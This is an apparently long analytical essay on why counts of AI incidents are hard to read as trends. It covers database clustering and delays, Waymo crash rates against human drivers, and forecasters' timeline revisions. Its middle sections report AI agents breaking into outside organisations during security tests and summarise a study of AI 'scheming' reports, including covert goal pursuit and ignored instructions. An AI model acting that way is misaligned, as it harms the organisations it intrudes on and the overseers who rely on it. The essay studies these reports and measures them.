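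Measuring aviation deaths per passenger mile separates changes in safety from growth in air travel. By this measure, deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Among AI systems, driverless cars come closest to having similar figures.

### One cause, many entries

The simple test above assumes that incidents happen independently. If one cause produces several entries, the test exaggerates how certain a change is. Suppose a record grows from 40 entries to 64. The formula gives a z of 2.4, which looks significant. But if every cause produced four entries, the number of causes grew from 10 to 16, and z is only 1.2. In general, with m entries per cause, the correct z is smaller by a factor of √m.

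The AIID's recent growth shows the problem. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and Atherton's next quarterly roundup covers 108. The entry numbers imply 109 for February to April 2026, and the count then rose to 148 for May to July. If entries are treated as independent events, the increase from 109 to 148 has a z-score of 2.4.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that the latest batch includes a cluster of cases from Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election there led the editor to search local coverage and then older stories. At least 15 of the 148 entries came from Kosovo. Counting them as one reduces the batch to 134 and z to 1.6, so one editor's search is enough to remove the apparent significance. Earlier batches may also contain clusters, which makes any test on these totals unreliable.

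Long-running stories can cause a similar problem in the OECD monitor. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to form a separate event. The software compares new events with existing ones and merges those that match, but it will miss some. If public interest keeps AI stories in the news longer, the count could rise without additional harm.

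An analyst can allow for clustering by grouping entries with the same system, cause and period, then counting the groups. Where the groups are unclear, the analyst can make a rough correction using how much counts vary between ordinary weeks or months. If the variance of monthly counts is four times what it would be for independent events, the standard error is twice as large.

### Old events in new batches

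An event can enter a database months or years after it happened. Of the first 122 entries in the AIID's batch for May to July 2026, 41 are dated within those months, 78 are older, going back as far as 2020, and three have no date. Most of the growth in a quarter's new entries may therefore reflect how much older material the editors worked through.

Counting by event date avoids this mixture but undercounts recent periods. Stanford's yearly series begins in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so it counts by event date. At least 37 of the new entries concern events in 2025. Adding them raises Stanford's earlier count from 362 to 399, an increase of 10%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series, warns that the counts for past years keep changing.

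Reporting delay can therefore hide a real increase for a while. Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent cases of a disease, and they correct for it using past delays. If editors have usually recorded 40% of a quarter's events by the time the quarter ends, a quarter with 40 recorded events will probably end up with about 100. The correction fails if the delay changes. If the editors now record 60% by the end of the quarter, the final number will be only about 67.

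To make such corrections, an analyst needs to know when each event happened and when it entered the record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event, and to use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report only if they cannot establish when the event happened. These fallback dates make some events appear later than they were.

### When the definition changes

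The AIID's criteria have changed as new kinds of harm appeared. After two years of submissions, the database had a backlog of material that did not meet its definition of an incident (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). It now records risks that have not yet caused a known event separately, as "issues". It records new events as "variants" when they involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms.

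Editors can group repeated harms under a known incident as variants. If editors do this more often as a harm becomes common, the number of incidents will grow more slowly than the harm. They can also create a separate incident when a case seems important enough, so the count depends partly on their judgement.

The October 2026 guide from Atherton and McGregor clarifies that a coordinated campaign and an important event within it can each have an entry. It also adds vocabulary for AI agents, which should make cases easier to find but could make agent incidents seem to increase at that date. Under another rule, an event usually counts as near harm if a bystander stops a malfunctioning robot, but usually doesn't count if the robot's own safeguard stops it. Better safeguards would therefore lower the count even if robots malfunctioned just as often.

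The OECD changed its whole method in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older system, which included a score for how negative the first five sentences of an article were. The OECD is now reclassifying its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, an analyst should not treat a jump in the count around November 2024 as a real rise in incidents.

### The agent break-ins of 2026

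In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses three recent cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Nobody had specifically authorised the actions, and the cases became public within a few weeks of each other.

The table lists these break-ins alongside related Meta and Google events from the AIID. The OpenAI dates come from the company's August report on the incident and coverage in Fortune, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency. For Meta and Google, the last column shows when the AIID added the event, which can be later than the first press report.

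| Company | Event | When it happened in 2026 | When it became public or entered the AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | An internal agent's advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised staff | 18 March | May–July |
| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during badly configured security tests | From April | 30 July |
| Google | A criminal group allegedly used Gemini for text-message scams | 1 May | By the end of July |
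| Meta | A support chatbot reportedly enabled takeovers of Instagram accounts | 31 May | By the end of July |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test | 11–13 July | 16 July |

The OpenAI break-in was disclosed first, and break-ins at four organisations became public within two weeks. But Anthropic's first break-in happened about three months before OpenAI's. A chart by disclosure date therefore shows a sudden outbreak in late July, while a chart by event date shows a problem that had existed since at least April.

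The first disclosure in a series like this gives other companies a reason to search their old logs. Suppose one break-in happens every month, but nobody notices one until July. In August, the companies search their records and disclose the six from January to June along with August's. Monthly disclosures are then zero from January to June, 1 in July, 7 in August and 1 in September, although the true rate never changed. An analyst who looked only at disclosures would think break-ins had surged and then quickly subsided.

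Counting incidents by the date they happened solves only part of this problem. If the companies had kept logs only since April, their searches would find nothing earlier, and the break-ins would seem to have begun in April. A thorough search also raises the share of incidents reported for the months it covers. To compare those months with earlier ones, an analyst needs to know which models and tests each company searched, how far back it went, and how many searches found nothing.

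The choice of unit can greatly change the total. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test joined the attack on Hugging Face. That event counts as about 700 incidents if the unit is the agent, but one if it is the organisation. Anthropic's three break-ins may not be independent either, since they all happened during badly configured tests. Counting by company would give two cases in total, one for OpenAI and one for Anthropic.

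So few cases are weak evidence of a trend on their own. Even if no agent had broken into an outside organisation in the previous year, four independent break-ins the next year would not quite be statistically significant. With equal exposure and an unchanged rate, all four would fall in the second year by chance one time in sixteen. The models' growing abilities are better evidence of a real change than the count is. IST asks whether leading developers have crossed a shared capability threshold. Researchers could check this by running older and newer models through the same tests in a properly isolated environment, which would hold exposure and reporting constant.

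The AIID's entries for Google and Meta also show why the definition matters. In the Google case, people allegedly used a model to commit fraud, which is different from an agent exceeding its permissions. But Atherton puts both kinds in a single category, agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which has 11 of the 148 new entries. Several notable agent events from late July missed the cutoff for that batch, so they will count toward the next quarter's total.

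### A study of scheming reports on X

The most detailed attempt to separate growth in incidents from growth in attention is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The researchers searched for public evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers or users did not intend. They also included related behaviour even if it was not covert, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

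They collected posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain words suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and include either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that looked more like scheming than an ordinary error, even if the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor.

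| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

To remove duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups about the same product and type of action if they fell within 60 days of each other and their texts were similar enough. They also checked 14 viral incidents by hand. These steps keep multiple posts about one event from inflating the count. But a viral post can still lead other users to notice and share similar experiences of their own, which count as separate incidents.

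The study compares the number of incidents with two measures of general discussion. The first month runs from 12 October to 12 November 2025 and the last from 9 February to 12 March 2026.

| Series | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

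Chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase. Each of the two months has 32 days, and the published test statistic implies that daily counts varied about 1.6 times as much as they would if events were independent. Even allowing for that variation, the increase is more than ten standard errors. The test treats each day as independent, which overstates the certainty if a topic stays popular for weeks, but the increase is so large that this probably makes little difference.

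Dividing the 4.9-fold increase by the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts leaves a factor of about 2.9. Growth in general discussion of scheming, the most obvious alternative explanation, therefore cannot explain the whole increase. The correction could even be too strong, since a real increase in bad behaviour would itself cause more discussion.

The remaining factor of 2.9 combines several changes. If people used agents 2.9 times as much in the last month as in the first, the rate of incidents per unit of use would be unchanged. Use could have grown that much. During the study, developers released several models suited to long tasks, and a popular open-source agent framework called OpenClaw appeared. People also began giving agents access to email, files and production software, where errors are more noticeable than in a chat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge having no data on how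 many interactions could have led to an incident. They list more agent use, a greater tendency to scheme and changes in reporting as possible causes.

Scoring every month's posts with the same model avoids the changes in definition that affect the AIID. On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. However, 516 of the 698 incidents (74%) scored 5, the minimum to be counted. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182 incidents, and repeating the comparison with those would show whether the increase depends on borderline cases.

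Scheming is also hard to tell from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have evaded an instruction or misunderstood it. Screenshots can be fake, and X users who post about AI are more likely than most people to use coding agents. A constant rate of error or bias would not create a trend, but the mix of users and tasks may have changed over five months.

The study is therefore much stronger evidence of a rise in publicly documented incidents than of a rise in the rate at which agents scheme. Few of the incidents would appear in other records. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) lists the study's nearly 700 cases as a single entry.

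### Comparing incidents with AI news

Correcting for the total amount of AI news suggests the opposite. The OECD says that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if incident stories rose by 50% while AI news doubled, their share would fall by a quarter.

This does not contradict the study of X. The OECD covers all kinds of AI harm, and its comparison group includes stories about products, investments and politics. A boom in business news would lower the share of incident stories even if harm per use increased. The study of X covers a narrower kind of behaviour and compares it with complaints and discussions about AI. Both use attention as a proxy for reporting, and neither measures use.

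*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* applies the same idea within the OECD's data. It sorts incidents and hazards into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Using shares removes any growth in attention that affects all themes equally, so the method can show whether cyberattacks, for example, are becoming more prominent relative to other harms. The paper finds that some themes are gaining visibility while others are declining or appear intermittently. But the shares must add up to 100%, so a theme's share can fall while its incidents increase, and the shares cannot show whether the total number of incidents is rising.

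### What would make a trend test possible

The most useful missing number is how much people use each kind of system. Developers could publish this without revealing their business volumes, because a trend test needs only the change in use. For example, an index that starts at 100 and reaches 240 a year later would be enough. Agents that can change files or spend money should have a separate index from ordinary chatbots, since an hour of use carries different risks for each.

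Developers could avoid much of the reporting problem by examining a random sample of sessions each month, whether or not anyone complained. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that companies' internal monitoring could establish how often specific behaviour occurs. Developers would have to use the same scoring method every month and have people check the sessions a classifier flags. If one session in 10,000 contained a real incident and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000, false alarms would outnumber real incidents by about ten to one.

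If incidents are independent and the samples in both periods are the same size, a test needs about 24 incidents in the first period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate. Detecting a 25% increase takes about 280. At one incident per 10,000 sessions in the first period, that means sampling about 240,000 sessions per period to detect a doubling and 2.8 million to detect a 25% increase. Large developers could collect samples of this size automatically, but they would need larger ones if incidents were clustered.

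Researchers who cannot see internal logs can estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two public lists. Suppose one list contains 100 incidents, another contains 60, and 30 appear on both. The first list includes half of the incidents on the second, which suggests that it includes half of all incidents and that the true total is about 200. Repeating the calculation each year would show whether the share reported was changing. The estimate is reliable only if the lists were compiled independently. The AIID and the OECD monitor both use news reports, so they tend to include the same prominent cases and miss the same obscure ones, which would make the estimated total too low. If researchers could get random log samples, comparing those with news reports would be better.

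Mandatory reporting could raise and stabilize the share of incidents that get reported. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. They consider that too slow for an emergency, but it is fast enough for measuring a trend. Measuring a trend depends more on a fixed definition of a serious incident, penalties that make companies report consistently, and a record of when each incident happened and when the company found and reported it.

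When such a duty begins, regulators can measure how much it raises the count if the old and new records overlap for at least a year. If the new record contains three times as many incidents as the old one for the same months, an analyst can use that ratio to connect the two series, provided the old record's methods and staffing stay the same during the overlap.

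## Driverless cars, where exposure is known

Driverless taxis have the best-measured incident record of any AI system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Police records and traffic surveys show how often people crash in the same cities. An analyst can therefore calculate Waymo's crashes per mile and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

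The incident counts would look alarming if we didn't know the mileage. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found 977 separate incidents in all companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives 797 crashes for Waymo alone in six months. But Waymo's cars covered only about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, and about as many in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

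### What a record without deaths can prove

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the policy research institute RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

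A shorter record without fatal crashes is only weak evidence of a low death rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. If each fatal crash means one death, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Human drivers would have had a 58% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash.

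Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. If h is the human rate and a is the lower rate of the driverless cars, then the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference are

n = a · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

The first number in the bracket sets the confidence at 95% and the second sets the power at 80%. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. About 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of detecting the 20% improvement.

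Detecting a large improvement, or a change in a common event, takes far fewer miles. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that their death rate was lower. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in them.

### Waymo's record so far

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers after its cars had driven 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS stands for automated driving system) reports that they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile. A second peer-reviewed paper, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types. Waymo's summary lists 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists, 82% fewer involving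 motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections.

Waymo's newest release covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance and how many Waymo had, whoever was at fault. The rate ratio is Waymo's number divided by the human number. The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the human rate as exact.

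| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.16 |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.06–0.26 |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.02–0.06 |
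| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 0.52 | 0.42–0.64 |

There is very strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury and airbag crashes than the average driver on the city streets where Waymo operates. Serious injuries are almost certainly rarer too, although the estimate of how much rarer is based on three crashes. The advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, partly because a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

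Deaths are still too rare to judge the death rate of driverless cars. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of RAND's standard. A single death would raise the upper limit on the estimated rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles. The low number of serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, but does not measure that rate directly.

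The same problem affects cities where Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it has had none in those cities. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without one put the upper limit on Waymo's crash rate at 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven fewer than 9 million miles, the upper limit is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so its cars could be more dangerous than human drivers there and still have had no serious-injury crash.

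### Disputes over the human baseline

NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore multiplies the human crash rate from police reports by 1/(1 − 0.32), or 1.47. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities, but the corrected human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference. The airbag comparison uses no correction and also gives an 82% reduction.

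Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles in a crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look nearly twice as high as it is.

Location makes a larger difference. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times the 1.95 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used whole urban areas. They found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than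 human drivers, IIHS study finds*, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different outcomes and years, but the choice of area may explain part of the gap, because a baseline that includes quiet suburbs is too low if Waymo drives mainly in dense districts.

Critics in Infobae's article object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed part of this objection using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower than for all drivers and 86% lower than for drivers of recent models. Bodily injury claims were 92% and 90% lower. Older cars therefore explain little of the difference. But nobody records the mileage of sober, attentive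 drivers separately, so there is no comparable baseline for them. If their rate of injury crashes were half the average, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs.

The IIHS study provides the best independent check. Its three researchers read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of that 22% involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Counting error alone gives a range of about 60% to 76% for the reduction. The judgements are subjective, but even if twice as many Waymo crashes had met the standard, the reduction would be 37%.

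The check is only partly independent, because the mileage still came from Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for them. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. An injury rate does not include those events, even if it is accurate.

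### New software and new cities

Lorenzo Strigini points out, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that RAND's calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities, so its crash rate changes over time. If each major software release counted as a new driver, the mileage count would restart at zero with each release. A release that drove 50 million miles without a death would support only a weak upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles.

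Waymo avoids this problem by pooling all its miles, but pooling can hide a recent change. If its injury rate had doubled during the latest 50 million miles, the published reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

Pooled figures can also suggest an improvement that the data barely support. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, 94% fewer at 220 million and 95% fewer at 271 million. If the human benchmark stayed about the same, each percentage corresponds to a total of three crashes, with none added in the last 100 million miles. Even if the crash rate were constant, all three crashes would fall in the first 171 million miles about one time in four. A late police report could also add a crash to the recent total.

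A change in where the cars drive can also move the average. At Waymo's current injury rates, the reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. A fleet with 80% of its miles in Phoenix would have a combined reduction of 80%. With 80% of its miles in San Francisco, the combined reduction would be 89%, even though the cars drove no better in either city.

An analyst looking for a departure from the trend should therefore calculate a separate rate for each quarter and city. At its current mileage, Waymo has about 34 injury crashes a quarter, enough for a rise of roughly 40% to be statistically significant. Serious-injury crashes are so rare that a doubling of their rate would take nearly two years to detect, even if the analyst knew the old rate exactly.

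### The break of June 2025

The federal rules for reporting crashes changed during Waymo's fastest growth, when NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, hospital treatment, an airbag, a tow-away or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. They report other crashes monthly, but the order now exempts many with damage of $1,000 or less. For example, Waymo may no longer have to report a crash in which another car gently bumps one of its stopped cars.

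That could lower the total considerably even if safety doesn't change. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. The order also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Duplicates and updates had been so common that Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. NHTSA keeps the files from before and after the change separate, and an analyst should not combine their totals into one series.

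Airbag crashes remain comparable because both versions of the order required companies to report them. Waymo states that the order also covers every injury crash, but its wording lets a company leave out a crash with a minor injury and no hospital treatment if another vehicle struck the company's car and the damage was $1,000 or less. Front-to-rear crashes are Waymo's most common injury crashes, so this exemption could slightly lower its injury rate after June 2025 unless Waymo reports such cases anyway.

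Smaller changes can also disrupt the comparison. The new form dropped the zip code of each crash, which made it harder to match crashes to local human rates until NHTSA restored the field in September 2025. Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the revision does little about companies that fail to report crashes. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, NHTSA has proposed to consider whether a permanent rule should require companies to report their fleet sizes and miles driven. These figures would allow comparisons between companies.

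### What other AI records would need

Developers of other AI systems would have to publish usage figures, as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive. Incident reports should also name the model version and the kind of task, so that an analyst can tell a change in the system from a change in how people use it.

The record should include some outcomes that, like airbag deployments, take little judgement to identify. For AI agents, these could be deleting data without approval or entering a computer system without permission. Regulators could revise the rules for minor incidents as they learn more, but should keep the definitions of these outcomes fixed.

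A human baseline would be harder to find, since few employers record how often staff make such mistakes per hour of work. But to judge a trend, an analyst can compare a model with an earlier one doing the same tasks. Where exposure is unknown, an analyst can compare the mix of incident types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for crashes, but this has the same limits as the OECD's theme shares.

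Even with good data, heavy use makes the standard hard to meet. If an agent completes a million sessions without a serious incident, the upper limit on its rate of serious incidents is about 3 per million sessions. Over a billion sessions, that rate would still allow 3,000 serious incidents.

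## How forecasters have read apparent departures

Waymo's injury rate is based on 183 crashes over hundreds of millions of miles, but forecasters of AI usually have to respond to one or two new results at a time. The history of economic forecasting and experiments on judgement show that people in this position react too strongly to noisy results and too slowly to real changes.

### When people react too much or too little

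Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied both mistakes with coloured balls. Participants watched balls being drawn one at a time from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the process could switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for accurate estimates.

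Participants knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, so Massey and Wu could calculate the correct answer after every ball. They varied the chance of a switch from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix of colours from 60/40 to 90/10. Both strongly affect that answer. With a 2% chance and 60/40 bins, three blue balls in a row at the start raise the probability of a switch to only 13%. With a 20% chance and 90/10 bins, a single blue ball raises it to 69% and a second to 96%.

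Participants paid too much attention to the colours of the balls and too little to the process that produced them. They over-reacted most when switches were rare and the colours were poor evidence of a switch, and under-reacted most when switches were common and the colours were good evidence. The same pattern appeared in an experiment where participants predicted the colour of the next ball.

One new score on a capability index is weak evidence of a change in trend, like one ball from the 60/40 bins, because its margin of error is more than half of what the trend adds in four months. If the pace of AI progress rarely changes, people will tend to overreact to such a score. But the pace may have changed in both 2024 and late 2025, and if changes are that common, the greater risk is reacting too slowly. Nobody knows how often the pace changes, so two careful forecasters can respond quite differently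 to the same score.

### How long economists took to notice faster growth

American productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour of work, slowed in the early 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), Edge, Laubach and Williams compared both changes with economists' forecasts at the time and found that the forecasts adjusted only gradually. Growth picked up around 1995, but most forecasters did not raise their long-run estimates much until about 1999.

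A simple rule described these forecasts very well:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest growth − old estimate)

K is the share of the gap between predicted and observed growth that a forecaster closes each year. Suppose growth rises permanently from 1.5% to 2.5% a year. A forecaster with a K of one fifth gets halfway to the new rate in about three years, while one with a K of one tenth takes about six and a half. A forecaster with a larger K recognizes real changes sooner but also reacts more to chance variation.

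The delay may not have been a mistake, because yearly productivity figures are noisy. But growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, so forecasters who became convinced in 1999 had already missed nearly half of the fast period.

Kahn and Rich (2007), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify the 1990s speedup in productivity growth. They added data on consumption and workers' pay, which should also grow faster if the long-run trend has risen. They estimated that, with these data, their method would have detected the speedup within two years. They designed the method knowing that the speedup had happened, which probably makes it look better than it is. Still, the result suggests that an AI forecaster should look for both more benchmark scores and other measures that a real acceleration would affect, such as revenue.

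### How far one surprising result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the right size for an update:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the pace of AI progress has doubled, which is odds of 4 to 96, and new scores are ten times as likely under a doubled pace as under the old one. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 40 to 96, or a probability of about 29%. The probability would reach 50% if the scores were 24 times as likely under the doubled pace.

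The calculation has so far allowed only two possibilities. A level shift or a change in measurement could produce the same scores, so the forecaster should give these explanations some probability too. In the table, the scores are assumed to be equally likely under a level shift, a change in measurement or a doubled pace. The last column adds a second piece of evidence, which is that later models stay on the steeper path. This is four times as likely under a doubled pace as under any other explanation.

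| Probability of a rival explanation beforehand | Rival explanation after the scores | Doubled pace after the scores | Doubled pace after the later models too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29% | 63% |
| 5% | 28% | 22% | 53% |
| 10% | 44% | 18% | 46% |
| 20% | 63% | 13% | 37% |

In the third row, the forecaster should think it more likely than not that something has changed, but give only an 18% chance that the pace has doubled. Scores from later models help rule out a level shift. They help much less in ruling out a faulty measurement, because the same fault could inflate them too. To check for that fault, the forecaster needs a measure that doesn't share it.

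Each piece of evidence also counts only once. If the forecaster read two articles about the same scores and multiplied the odds by ten each time, the probability would rise to 81% instead of 29%. This mistake is easy to make when many commentators react to a single report.

### AI Futures' changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published its revisions in unusual detail. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two years. This was faster than the authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

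| Date of forecast | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 | A new model with limits on power, data centres and chips |
| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) | New estimates from coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely during 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

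The rows track different milestones, so they are not one series. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, reports that the December dates come from a model run and were about four years later than the old model's. It attributes the delay to the new model's physical limits on growth. METR now dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, so the forecasters moved their dates later two months after the pace may have risen. Also that December, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) described a year of debate about whether progress was slowing down.

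The group moved its dates earlier in April 2026, and slightly earlier again in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain their preferred method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. If U is the present speedup, U* the speedup at which AI counts as an automated coder, and D the time in which U − 1 doubles, then

time remaining = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

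Kokotajlo estimated a present speedup of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the target would be reached in May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model lets the doubling time shorten as automation spreads.

The result depends heavily on the present speedup, which is hard to measure. A METR study found speedups between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought selection had biased those numbers downward. A starting speedup of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

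Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because calculations from speedup, revenue and time horizons all gave him similar dates. But this is weaker evidence than agreement between three people, because he supplied the estimates for all three calculations, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

After METR's report appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) calculated that it implied AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive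 before 2028.

A surprise that the model gave a 4% chance makes a flaw in the model more likely but does not prove one, since such events sometimes happen. Lifland and colleagues looked for a flaw but reached no strong conclusion, and they describe their analysis as highly preliminary. They still used the model for one of their new forecasts, after discarding the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

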